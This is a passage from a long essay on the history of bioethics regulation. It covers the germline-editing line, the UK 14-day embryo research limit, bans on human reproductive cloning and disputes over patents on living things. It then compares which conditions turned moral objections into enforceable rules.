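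According to the trade newsletter the Pink Sheet, Rifkin also proposed amendments to the NIH guidelines that would have prohibited any experiment that moved a genetic trait between human beings and the germline of another mammal, in either direction. An inspector could have enforced this ban by checking which genes a laboratory used. But it would also have stopped researchers from breeding mice with human genes, now a common way to study human disease. Rifkin's stated purpose, to protect the "biological integrity" of every mammalian species, was much vaguer than the ban, since the genes of every species change over time.

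The resolution kept Congress's attention on germline changes, and the Office of Technology Assessment cited it as one reason for the renewed interest in human genetics. But the distinction between heritable and non-heritable changes predated the religious leaders' resolution. The commission had marked heritable changes for scrutiny seven months earlier, and in 1982 the Council of Europe's assembly had called for a right to a genetic inheritance free of interference, with some exceptions. There is stronger evidence that the 1980 letter changed what the government did, because the commission named it as the reason for its study.

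### From a moral line to a rule

The line between somatic and germline changes appealed to many researchers because it separated what they hoped to do soon from what frightened the public. The Office of Technology Assessment used a severe immune disorder called ADA deficiency as an example. Patients lack a working gene for an enzyme, so toxic chemicals build up in their bodies, and without treatment they usually die before age two. Doctors hoped to remove some of a child's bone marrow, insert a normal gene into its cells and put them back. Capron argued in *Human Genetic Engineering* (1984) that this was in effect an organ transplant in which the patient was also the donor. He thought altering an embryo would be much more troubling because it meant creating people with the intention of changing them without their consent, and because later generations would inherit any mistake.

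According to the encyclopedia article *Genetic Engineering, Human*, supporters of somatic therapy won public approval and funding by drawing this line and another between therapy and enhancement. So the distinction helped somatic therapy go ahead as well as restricting other work. Some religious bodies also grew more favourable to genetic engineering. The National Council of Churches (1986), one of the three organisations behind the letter to Carter, called it "one of the most significant scientific achievements in history", though it still saw new theological questions in it.

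Martin Cline's case had shown that somatic treatment needed its own rules. In 1980 Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university's review board refused permission because it wanted more animal research first, and NIH later took away some of his funding. In 1985 the NIH committee published guidance on what gene therapy proposals had to contain. The committee would consider somatic treatments but would not "at present" entertain proposals for germline changes. In 1990 doctors at NIH gave the first approved gene therapy to a four-year-old girl with ADA deficiency.

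The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty, allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". In the United States, Congress has used spending law since the end of 2015 to bar the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from using its funds to review any trial in which scientists intentionally give a human embryo a heritable change. A trial cannot lawfully start without that review, so the restriction effectively bans such trials, but it does not ban privately funded laboratory research.

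| Rule | Act | Marker | Party bound | Body that checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Splicing genes without the required containment | The laboratory's equipment and strain of bacterium | Researchers with federal money | NIH and local committees |
| Oviedo Convention, 1997 | Altering genes in order to change those of descendants | The aim of the treatment | Countries that ratified it | National authorities |
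| US spending law, from 2015 | Reviewing a trial that uses embryos with heritable changes | The change described in the application | The FDA | Congress |
| Chinese criminal law, 2021 | Implanting a gene-edited embryo | The embryo's DNA | Anyone in China | Police and courts |

The Oviedo Convention has the weakest marker of the four because it depends on aim, which nobody can observe. Its drafters had a good reason to mention aim, since chemotherapy and radiation can also alter a patient's sperm or eggs, and few people would want to forbid them. But a doctor who edited an embryo to spare a child some disease could claim that changing the child's descendants was only a side effect. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* rejects that reading and takes the article to forbid all germline changes, even those that would prevent a lethal condition.

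None of these rules mentions God. The Catholic Church accepts the same distinction between somatic and germline therapy, also largely because of risk. The Vatican's *Dignitas Personae* (2008) permits somatic therapy in principle but rejects germline therapy in the present state of research because of the possible harm to offspring. It accuses only people who would use genetic engineering to produce a new type of human being of trying to take the Creator's place.

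### The births of 2018

For three decades the line was easy to keep because nobody could reliably alter an embryo. That began to change with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Chinese researchers used it on human embryos in 2015. The law journal article *Human Germline Editing* (2023) quotes the geneticist Edward Lanphier, who wanted to "pause this research" for a broad discussion. Laboratories in London and Stockholm went ahead with government approval, though not to start pregnancies. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, the organisers of an international summit wrote that clinical use would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus".

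In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Almost everyone agreed that he had crossed the line against germline editing, and a DNA test could show it. Oversight failed, since no regulator stopped the pregnancies and the world learned of them only after the fact. A Chinese court jailed him in 2019 for practising medicine illegally, an offence not specific to germline editing. China's parliament then made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo.

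Religious and political bodies condemned He Jiankui's experiment for several reasons. The Southern Baptist Convention (2019) objected partly because his research had destroyed more than two dozen embryos. Southern Baptists would consider that just as serious if he had edited no genes. A US Senate resolution (Congressional Record, 2019) opposed the experiments but noted that there was no international agreement on whether such trials should proceed.

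### Has the barrier fallen?

Even as scientists condemned He, some treated the line against germline editing as temporary. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit*, from the meeting where he defended his work, said that germline editing "could become acceptable in the future" if researchers dealt with the risks and met other conditions. The sociologist John Evans has long argued that experts narrowed this public debate to questions of means. In *Setting Ethical Limits on Human Gene Editing* (2021), he describes a slope from curing a patient's own cells down to a society that designs its children. The germline was the barrier on that slope for about fifty years. Evans argues that it is now too weak to stop anyone, and that most of the possible barriers further down are not strong enough to replace it.

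Evans describes the argument among experts, but the law has moved differently. China's ban took effect in the year his article appeared. *Deliberate germline editing in human beings* (January 2021), by members of the social affairs committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, still called the germline a line "viewed as ethically inviolable" and reported that every European Union country prohibited changes to it. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other bodies in the field called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. As of 2026 there is no worldwide treaty. The Oviedo article and the Chinese ban have no expiry date, but the American restriction lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

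The legal barrier is therefore stronger than the reasons people give for it. Many of those reasons concern safety, and they will weaken if editing becomes reliable, as the case for strict containment did after 1976. Rifkin's worry about where to stop would remain. The obvious replacement for the barrier is a line between therapy and enhancement, but that line has no natural marker. The National Academies found "little basis for deeming any one condition normal", because people differ so widely in any trait. Regulators could still set a numerical cutoff, as the FDA did for growth hormone, but they would need another for every trait that parents might want to change.

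## How did a dispute about the embryo produce a 14-day limit?

In July 1978 an Englishwoman, Lesley Brown, gave birth to the first child conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and put the embryo into the womb. The technique usually failed. Doctors who wanted to improve it had to study embryos in the laboratory, most of which they would then destroy.

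Some people believed an embryo had the same right to life as a child, so they thought any research on embryos was wrong. Others thought an embryo mattered no more than any other human cells, or that it mattered somewhat but not enough to outweigh the hope of treating infertility and inherited disease. The two sides had little room to compromise. The prospect of a cure would not persuade people who thought the research killed someone, and people who saw only a cluster of cells saw no reason to give up that prospect.

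Many opponents had religious reasons. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics institute, cites a prominent Christian belief that the embryo is "under the care of God". But Christians have disagreed about when the soul arrives, and the briefing describes a Jewish view that it arrives at 40 days and that full moral status begins at birth. The opponents' chief complaint was that researchers were killing human beings, which is somewhat different from playing God. This complaint was also harder to treat as a safety question than the fears about gene splicing had been, because even a perfectly safe experiment would destroy the embryo.

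### Why day 14?

In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, proposed a 14-day limit on keeping IVF embryos alive in the laboratory. An embryo takes about that long to finish implanting in the womb. The board considered research on IVF embryos ethically acceptable if researchers observed this limit and met other conditions. The department never acted on the proposal, and the board ceased to exist in 1980.

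The British government appointed its own committee in 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee's 1984 report, usually called the Warnock Report, also recommended 14 days, but for different reasons. Until about that day, an embryo can still split into identical twins. An embryo that may yet become two people is hard to describe as one particular person, so it is hard to say who has died if a scientist destroys it. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will form, appears at about the same time. After that, the embryo can no longer split.

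The committee also considered pain. An embryo cannot feel pain before the streak appears, because its nervous system has not begun to form. This reason would allow a later limit than the argument from twinning, because an embryo with only the first traces of a nervous system cannot feel anything either. Setting the limit at the streak therefore left a wide margin for error about when pain begins.

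The committee did not claim that an embryo acquires moral status on day 14, and none of this shows that it does. The committee set aside the question of when life or personhood begins and asked instead "how it is right to treat the human embryo". It concluded that the law should give embryos some protection, but not absolute protection. It acknowledged how strongly people disagreed about embryo research, and the limit was a compromise that allowed some of it. Three of the sixteen members still dissented because they opposed all research on embryos.

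Warnock wanted a fixed number because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) reports that she freely admitted the number was arbitrary, although she said the committee had not drawn it out of a hat. Day 13 or day 15 would have served almost as well, but each laboratory could have interpreted a limit such as "the early stages of development" differently.

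In 2002 she told the House of Lords that she regretted the report's language about respect for the embryo, because embryos are poured down the sink after an experiment and nobody can do that respectfully. She said the committee had meant that nobody should use embryos frivolously. Her regret did not affect the 14-day limit, since an inspector can check it without deciding whether a scientist felt respect.

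### From a stage to a count of days

The dispute continued after the report. In 1985 Enoch Powell, a member of Parliament, introduced a bill that would have stopped research on embryos, and the House of Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66 at its first major vote. Opponents blocked the bill by using up the time for debate. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned for embryo research, and in April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow it.

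The dispute led to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. Under section 3, nobody may create, keep or use an embryo without a licence, and no licence can authorise "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak". Embryos do not all reach this stage at the same time, so the next subsection sets a limit in days. For legal purposes, the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" no later than the end of 14 days, beginning with the day the egg and sperm were mixed.

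If a laboratory mixes egg and sperm on 1 March, it must stop growing the embryo by the end of 14 March, even if its scientists can prove that the primitive streak has not formed. If the streak appears earlier, they must stop then. Time the embryo spends frozen does not count. Parliament later had to change the starting point because a cloned embryo does not come from mixing egg and sperm. Since a 2008 amendment took effect, the count has begun on the day "the process of creating the embryo began".

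The 14-day rule has all four parts of a testable rule. It forbids keeping or using a live human embryo outside the body past the limit. The scientist's purpose makes no difference, so good intentions are no defence, although a doctor might use them as one under the Oviedo Convention's article on germline changes.

An embryo reaches the limit when the primitive streak appears or the fourteenth day ends, whichever comes first. An inspector looking for the streak would need a microscope, some expertise and good timing. To count the days, she needs only the laboratory's records of when it created, froze or thawed, and destroyed the embryo. The limit's main weakness is that a laboratory could falsify those dates.

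The British limit binds everyone in the country, whether a university, a charity or a company pays for the work. The American guidelines on gene splicing had bound only researchers with federal money. Every licence also has a "person responsible", so the regulator knows whom to ask when something goes wrong.

The same Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which checks compliance by licensing and inspecting laboratories. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* describes it as the first body of its kind in the world. The courts can imprison people for up to ten years for keeping an embryo past the limit, and for up to two years for doing unlicensed work that could have been licensed.

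The licensing requirement matters as much as the 14-day limit. Laboratories need permission before they start, so the HFEA knows which ones to check. If Parliament had only banned research after day 14, officials would have had to find out for themselves who was growing embryos. The HFEA can also refuse a project that would stop on day 10 but has no good reason to use embryos, which is close to what Warnock said the committee had meant by respect.

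Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that copy some features of an early embryo. The 14-day limit is harder to apply to these models because they have no first day to count from. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics asks whether it is consistent to forbid a use of embryos and allow it in models that closely resemble them. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, as amended, lets ministers widen the legal meaning of "embryo" by regulation, but they would still have to choose a different marker for structures that do not develop on an embryo's timetable. They would also have to decide what the original limit was meant to protect, a question the Warnock committee deliberately left open.

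### Who was not satisfied

The limit gave little to people who reject all embryo research. They wanted scientists to leave embryos alone, but the law requires scientists to destroy them by day 14. In *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson acknowledges that some people still oppose any research and would therefore oppose extending the limit.

These opponents now have a reason to defend a limit they never thought strict enough, since the likely alternative is a later one. The campaign group Right To Life UK quotes Dawn Primarolo, a health minister who told Parliament in 2008 that restrictions including a 14-day limit on human-animal embryos were "genuine safeguards". It also cites Warnock's 2017 warning of a slippery slope if the 14-day limit were dropped. In December 2026 The Christian Institute, an evangelical campaign group, called the push for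 an extension "a moral outrage".

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, doubts that the rule was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that in 1990 nobody could keep an embryo alive for more than a few days, so the rule barely restricted scientists. They began asking for a longer limit when keeping embryos alive past day 14 started to look possible. She suggests that the rule may have been only a "pragmatic symbol" to show the public that some things were off limits.

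The chronology supports Smajdor up to 2016. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, scientists could grow embryos for five or six days at most when the rule was adopted. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University grew embryos almost to the limit and then destroyed them. Since then the rule probably has held scientists back, and in Britain it has done so for ten years. A purely symbolic rule would probably have been relaxed sooner. But Smajdor's point helps explain why the compromise was possible, because scientists gained legal permission for the research they could do and gave up only work that was not yet possible.

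The rule also benefited scientists by fostering public trust. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, credits that trust, along with the rule's clarity and stability, with making the rule a notable success in science policy.

### The push for a later limit

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed the 14-day rule in its guidelines, leaving research beyond that point to case-by-case review without setting a new maximum. British laboratories still had to obey the limit, because only Parliament can change the Act.

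The scientific case for an extension is that embryologists can rarely study development between days 14 and 28, when the embryo's organs begin to form and some birth defects arise. The tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or an abortion usually dates from about day 28 or later. In 2024 the HFEA recommended that the government extend the limit to 28 days, as Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports. In July 2025 a health minister, Baroness Merron, said the government had "no current plans" to extend it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025).

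Some people who accept embryo research think extending the 14-day limit would be premature. Research on embryos between days 7 and 14 is fairly new, and an embryo in a dish may not develop as it would in the womb, so observing it for longer might teach scientists less than they hope. When the Nuffield Council first examined the question, in 2017, it found no strong reason to expect rapid progress from a longer limit.

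The council has since changed its position. After an 18-month review, it recommended on 8 December 2026 that Parliament raise the maximum to 30 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Policy options for the future of the 14-day rule on human embryo research* (2026) proposes that scientists who want to go beyond day 14 justify a specific limit for each project, which the HFEA would make a condition of the licence. A project that needed only 20 days would have to stop at day 20. Compliance would be as easy to check as it is under the present rule, since an inspector would still count days, but the regulator would have more discretion over the limit.

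The Warnock committee chose day 14 largely because of what an embryo is like at that stage, but the case for day 30 in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) announcement is that scientists could watch the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. If the tube fails to close, the child may have spina bifida. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem-cell biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, adds that at 30 days an embryo is still a long way from feeling pain. One of the committee's reasons would therefore still hold. But by then the embryo can no longer become twins, and its nervous system has begun to form. People who accepted the 14-day limit because neither was true before then would need a new reason to accept a 30-day limit.

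Critics also dispute how much weight the expected benefits should have. Smajdor notes that the public learns of these benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from the change, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now seem exaggerated. Ben Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Arizona State University, accepts that later experiments would probably produce discoveries but denies that this justifies removing the boundary, according to Xu Yue (2026) in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, an article in the newspaper *China Science Daily*. He says nobody may destroy groups of neurons in a living person's brain for research, even if the person consents and the knowledge would certainly be valuable. His example shows that benefits alone are not enough, but it does not settle whether a 20-day embryo deserves the protection we give to a person, which is the question that divided people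 in 1978.

Warnock's worry about a slippery slope is reasonable whenever the people who set a limit admit that another number would have worked. A 30-day limit, for example, would be just as easy to count. Xu reports that the council's working group considered 56 days, the usual boundary between embryo and fetus, and found less public support for it. The group also considered either banning embryo research completely or removing every statutory limit. Its evidence on public opinion came partly from discussions with only 110 people, though Norah Fogarty of King's College London told the Science Media Centre that a group this small is normal for such an exercise. As of December 2026, Parliament has kept the limit at 14 days for 36 years, so there has been little sign of a slippery slope, but it is unclear whether Parliament will change the limit.

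## When did such objections lead to a flat ban, or to no rule?

The 14-day rule was a compromise that let scientists use embryos for a limited time. By contrast, many governments completely banned reproductive cloning, which means making a child who is a genetic copy of another person.

The bans on human reproductive cloning were a reaction to the cloning of a sheep. In February 1997 a British newspaper reported that Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned an adult ewe by replacing the nucleus of an egg with genetic material from one of her cells. They named the resulting lamb Dolly. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol to the Oviedo Convention that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. In 2001 the British Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than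 by fertilisation. That offence is easy to identify because a court needs to establish only how a laboratory made the embryo, not why.

### Why an American commission chose safety

According to a paper written for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, President Clinton suspended federal funding for human cloning within days, citing morality and spirituality. He gave the commission 90 days to advise him on the remaining issues.

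The commissioners heard from religious scholars that March, and *Religious Perspectives*, a chapter of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's later report, shows how much the scholars disagreed. Gilbert Meilaender, a Lutheran theologian, relied on an old distinction between begetting and making. Parents who beget a child receive an equal, while people who make a thing stand above it and shape it to their plans. Catholic witnesses called cloning a violation of human dignity, although one added that the cloned person's own dignity would be undiminished. But Rabbi Elliot Dorff could accept cloning under some conditions, including a commitment to care for the "mistakes" that early attempts would produce. Ted Peters found no theological principle that cloning necessarily violates.

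The commissioners also found five different warnings in the phrase "playing God". People who use it may mean that humans should not pry into the mysteries of life, that they lack the authority to decide when life begins or ends, that they judge from self-interest, that they cannot foresee what their actions will cause, or that they cannot control it. Animal experiments can provide evidence about foresight and control, but not about authority. Allen Verhey, a Protestant theologian who opposed human cloning, still thought the phrase too indiscriminate to guide anyone.

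The National Bioethics Advisory Commission looked for moral arguments whose premises people outside a religious tradition could also accept. Its members agreed on the risk to the child. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 eggs that the Scottish team had treated the same way, and nobody would accept such odds for a baby. The commission therefore recommended a federal law against trying to create a child by cloning. The law would bind private clinics as well as publicly funded ones, and Congress would have to review it after three to five years. Whether to ban cloning permanently was "for the moment, an open question".

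A Catholic who thought cloning always wrong and an infertile couple who would welcome it once it was safe could both support this law, but their agreement would end when the technique improved enough. Some believers also disliked what the law would not prohibit. Baptist Press, the Southern Baptists' news service, reported that the commission had aimed for "the common ground of safety concerns", but opened its story by saying that private clinics might go on to clone embryos. According to Religion News Service (1997), commission members were close to agreeing that medical research on cloned embryos should proceed.

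This gap stopped Congress from passing any ban. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted to prohibit all human cloning, starting with the embryo. The executive director of President Bush's Council on Bioethics explained in the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *To Clone or Not to Clone* that the Senate was stuck because a significant minority of senators wanted to allow cloning for medical research and another significant minority resisted any bill that would permit it. In 2002 the council published a case against producing children by cloning that did not depend on the current state of the technology, but the deadlock continued. The council itself pointed out that someone could think cloning wrong and still not want the state to police reproduction. In 2015, The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* was still calling for a definitive American prohibition.

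### A declaration without force

United Nations members had the same quarrel over a treaty first proposed in 2001. They all agreed on its terms but split over whether to forbid cloning for research too, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. The Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) reports that the countries seeking a total ban always had more votes, but never enough for a broad consensus. A treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, so a bare majority could have written a total ban, but the countries doing the research would have ignored it.

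They settled for a declaration, which the UN's legal committee approved in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35. Another 43 countries abstained, including all the Islamic nations, as Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) notes. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

The United Nations declaration on human cloning calls on countries to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life (United Nations, 2005). A government that opposes all cloning can read "inasmuch as" as "because", while one that funds research on cloned embryos can read it as "to the extent that" and conclude that its research is compatible with dignity. The declaration provides no test for deciding which reading is correct, creates no body to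 check compliance, and has no legal force. Britain voted against it and said it would not affect British research, while the Bush administration claimed it as a victory.

### Patents on living things

Religious opponents of patents on life had less success than opponents of cloning. In the 1970s, a U.S. patent let an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for 17 years. In 1972 the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty applied for one on a bacterium he had engineered to break down crude oil, and the patent office refused because bacteria are alive. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in his favour by five votes to four. It held that the law distinguishes products of nature from human inventions, and that a living thing can be either.

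Jeremy Rifkin's group, the Peoples Business Commission (1979), had filed a brief against the patent. Rifkin and his co-director had written a book called *Who Should Play God?*, but their brief relied mostly on the public interest. It argued that plant patents had reduced the variety of crops, that engineered microbes might escape, and that no workable definition of life would stop patents on microbes from leading to patents on animals. The justices called the warnings they had received a "gruesome parade of horribles" and said that only Congress could weigh them. They also doubted that refusing patents would stop the research. A lower-court judge had dismissed the fear of animal patents as far-fetched, but the patent office declared animals patentable in 1987 and a year later granted Harvard a patent on a mouse engineered to develop cancer.

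Opponents then tried Congress. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Hot Potato' for Congress* describes a three-day discussion in 1988 at which the National Council of Churches, the Humane Society and others worried that patents would encourage people to see animals as mere "human creations, inventions, and commodities". Two bills that year, one for a two-year moratorium on animal patents and one for a complete ban, failed. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called the theological arguments "difficult to resolve" because they usually rest on assumptions that others may not share. It also found that most arguments on either side concerned matters that patents would hardly affect, such as animal suffering or the release of new organisms, and that other laws could address many of them.

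*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that Senator Mark Hatfield read Rifkin's 1983 appeal against germline engineering into the Congressional Record. In 1992, according to BioWorld, Hatfield planned a three-year moratorium on patents covering animals and any human tissue, cell or gene. The Pink Sheet reports that he withdrew it in return for a promise of hearings.

The largest protest came on 18 May 1995, when about 185 religious leaders, including 91 Catholic bishops, issued a joint appeal that Rifkin had helped organise. The statement called humans and animals "creations of God" and said nobody should patent them as human inventions, as quoted by William Friend, one of the bishops, in *An Introduction to Genes and Patents*. Richard Land of the Southern Baptist Convention called gene patents a "usurpation of ownership rights of the sovereign of the universe" in the Roanoke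 Times' *Religious Leaders Speak Against Patenting Genes* (1995). A month later the Southern Baptist Convention resolved that humans are stewards of the earth, neither usurpers of God's prerogatives nor co-creators. It allowed people to own individual animals, but not a whole species and its offspring.

The signers wanted the patent office to stop issuing patents on genes and engineered animals until Congress could ban such patents, although no member of Congress had introduced a bill to do so. The Los Angeles Times' *Faiths Unite to Oppose Patents on Life Forms* reports that they did not object to patents on genetic techniques. Kenneth Carder, a Methodist bishop, told the newspaper that the scientists who identified oxygen had not claimed to own it, and that genes should be treated the same way.

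Carl Feldbaum, who spoke for the biotechnology industry, replied that a company with a patent does not own the gene, and that without patents companies could not have paid for the research behind 29 drugs then on sale. Alexander Capron thought a patent could fairly reward someone "for having investigated God's work". Religious writers were divided too. Friend wanted Catholics to treat human genes and animal genes as separate questions. In First Things' opposed essays on *Patenting Life*, a defender of patents called the whole dispute a "non-issue".

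Feldbaum's first point weakens Land's argument, because a temporary right to exclude competitors is much less than the ownership that Land thought belonged to God. It does not weaken Carder's comparison, which does not depend on theology. In 2013 the Supreme Court reached a conclusion close to Carder's when it held, in a case against Myriad Genetics, that nobody can patent a natural stretch of DNA merely by isolating it. The justices relied on the old rule against patenting products of nature. They still allowed patents on DNA made in a laboratory, and inventors could still patent engineered animals.

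### The exception for human organisms

American law did adopt one exclusion. In 1987 the patent office announced that it would allow patents on animals but reject any claim covering a human being, because the Constitution prohibits property in people. It advised applicants to add the word "non-human". In 2003, after researchers reported making embryos from a mixture of male and female cells, Congressman Dave Weldon proposed an amendment to support this policy. The amendment became part of the yearly spending law and barred the office from using its funds to issue patents on human organisms. Congress made the exclusion permanent in the *Leahy-Smith America Invents Act* (2011). Under the new section, quoted in Patently-O's *Patents Directed to Human Organisms* (2011), "no patent may issue on a claim directed to or encompassing a human organism".

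Patently-O complained that this wording was too uncertain for inventors to rely on. The biotechnology industry had already objected in 2003 that it might cover stem cells or even artificial limbs. Weldon replied, in documents that Congressman Christopher Smith (2011) put on the record in *America Invents Act*, that an embryo is an organism and a stem cell is not, a distinction federal officials had used for years to decide what research to fund. The patent office could go on patenting animals with a few human genes and rejecting half-human embryos. The amendment took nothing away from anyone, because the office had never issued a patent on a human organism.

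Torrance (2015), in *A Natural Experiment on Innovation Without Patents*, attributes the exclusion mainly to moral repugnance at research that could lead to inventions involving human beings, and at the idea of owning them. Fear of accidents played little part. The exclusion forbids only patents, so scientists may still make what they cannot patent, and Torrance points out that researchers in the field now have less reason to worry about infringing new patents. Congress may therefore have made the research it found repugnant slightly easier.

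### Evans's explanation

The Office of Technology Assessment and the cloning commission both preferred arguments that did not depend on religious premises. John Evans set out to explain this preference in *Playing God?* (2002). He distinguishes "thick" debate, in which people argue about which ends are worth pursuing and whether a technology is consistent with them, from "thin" debate, in which they take the ends for granted and ask only which means would best achieve them. In a thick debate about cloning, people would ask whether parents should choose a child's genes at all, while in a thin one they would assume that everyone wants healthy children and free choices, and ask whether cloning provides them at an acceptable risk.

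Evans traced the change by analysing writing on human genetic engineering from 1958 to 1995 and the texts of two commissions, one set up by the government and one by the United Methodist Church. In his account, scientists dominated the early debate and spoke openly about improving the human species. In the mid-1960s theologians began to challenge that aim. One, Paul Ramsey, wrote that people "ought not to play God before they learn to be men". Legislators were starting to consider restrictions, so scientists retreated to the more modest aim of curing disease and steered the debate towards government advisory commissions.

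These commissions judged technologies by a short list of accepted aims: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's choices and treating them fairly. The profession of bioethics grew up around this work. Evans argues in *What is Bioethics?* that the main cause was the rise, in the 1970s and 1980s, of a bureaucratic state that was itself "a consumer of bioethics". An official who has to justify a decision to citizens of every religion needs aims that few of them dispute and a way to compare the options. Theological arguments lost ground, as did secular arguments that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences.

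The cloning commission fits this account well, since it discussed Meilaender's argument respectfully for several paragraphs but based its recommendation on risk. Bush's council fits less well because it argued openly about what children and families are for, even though it was also an advisory commission. Its argument did not become law either.

Paul Root Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, called the book excellent but imperfect. He objected that Evans defined bioethicists by the way they argue, which excluded anyone who debated ends. That left out Ramsey, whom most bioethicists regard as a founder of the field, and Leon Kass, whom Bush had chosen to chair his council. This is a serious objection, because the definition makes Evans's finding that bioethicists don't debate ends partly circular. It weakens his claim about commissions less, since he could still compare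 their publications with earlier work by theologians. Wolpe also disputed that claim, noting that the commissions' documents discuss human dignity and the purposes of science.

Wolpe also suggested that commissions in a liberal democracy should avoid ultimate ends, which citizens can debate in newspapers, in churches and "around watercoolers". Wolpe thus accepts much of what Evans describes and defends it. However, watercooler conversations do not help to write the rules, as commissions do.

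Juho Ritola, a Finnish philosopher, thought Evans had neglected the content of the arguments. His example was "playing God", a phrase that can be read to cover everything people do or nothing they ever could. *Splicing Life* had criticised "interfering with nature" in the same way. Officials may have ignored "playing God" because nobody had given it a usable meaning. Ritola also denied that thick debate is only for people who believe in absolute duties, since someone who judges acts by their consequences can argue about ends just as well.

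The *Journal of the Society of Christian Ethics* held a symposium on the book in 2004 with Evans, Meilaender, the theologians John Berkman and Stanley Hauerwas, the philosopher of religion Jeffrey Stout, and James Childress. Childress had a personal stake in the argument because he had co-written the textbook that made the four accepted ends standard in bioethics and had served on the cloning commission.

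The patent dispute gives some support to Evans's emphasis on institutions. Congress, whose members answer to voters, banned patents on human organisms because it found them repugnant, without waiting for a safety argument. A court and an advisory office had both declined to act on broader objections of the same kind.

### What favoured a rule

Five conditions seem to have helped turn an objection into a testable rule: a marker that outsiders could observe, a point of control such as a licence or a grant, a body that people trusted to set the limit, a low burden of compliance, and a safety argument for the same rule.

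| Proposed rule | Marker | Point of control | Who drew the line | Cost at the time | Safety argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment for gene splicing | Equipment and strain | Federal grants | NIH committee | Moderate | Strong | Rule, later relaxed |
| No germline changes in patients | DNA of the embryo | Grants and trial approval | NIH committee, then legislatures | Low | Strong | Rules in many countries |
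| No embryo research after 14 days | Count of days | Licence | Warnock committee | Low until 2016 | Weak | Rule |
| No cloned children | Origin of the embryo | Fertility clinics | Advisers and legislatures | Low | Strong | Bans in many countries, but not from Congress |
| No cloning for research, worldwide | Origin of the embryo | None | Nobody both sides accepted | High | Weak | Non-binding declaration |
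| No patents on genes or animals | Wording of the claim | Patent office | Nobody | High | Weak | No ban |
| No patents on human organisms | Wording of the claim | Patent office | Patent office, then Congress | Low | None | Rule |

A marker and a point of control were not enough to produce a ban. Religious leaders objected to gene patents in 1995, and a ban would have been about as easy to enforce as the 14-day limit on embryo research, because an examiner reads every claim before a patent issues. They failed because companies had a great deal of money at stake and because refusing patents would not have made anyone noticeably safer.

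The burden a proposal would have placed on researchers or companies best matches its outcome. No proposal in the table that would have burdened them heavily became a binding rule. Several of the successful proposals were easy to comply with because nobody could yet do what they forbade. Legislators who wanted a limit therefore had their best chance early, although a rule that is easy to comply with may also change little, as Anna Smajdor complained about the 14-day limit.

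A safety argument helped people with different beliefs support the same rule, but it wasn't always needed. Parliament adopted the 14-day limit on embryo research with little appeal to safety, and Congress barred patents on human organisms with no appeal to it. Relying on safety also has a drawback, because regulators may relax a rule once the danger seems small, as they did with the gene-splicing guidelines.

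Trust is harder to judge, because people may come to trust a body after its rule has worked. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that three members of an NIH working group drafted the agency's wording on germline changes over lunch on 1 April 1985, and that this wording seems to have guided policy until 2019. Few legislatures could have acted so quickly. Trust can also make a rule hard to revise. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* warns that moving the limit might weaken public confidence in regulators, because regulators have so often cited it as a safeguard.

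Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee a rule. A proposed ban on cloned children had a clear marker, clinics to inspect, a presidential commission's support, almost no drawbacks and a strong safety argument. It failed in Congress because senators tied it to research cloning, and neither side would accept a law limited to the question they agreed on. In Britain, opponents of embryo research were just as unwilling to compromise, but the House of Commons outvoted them.

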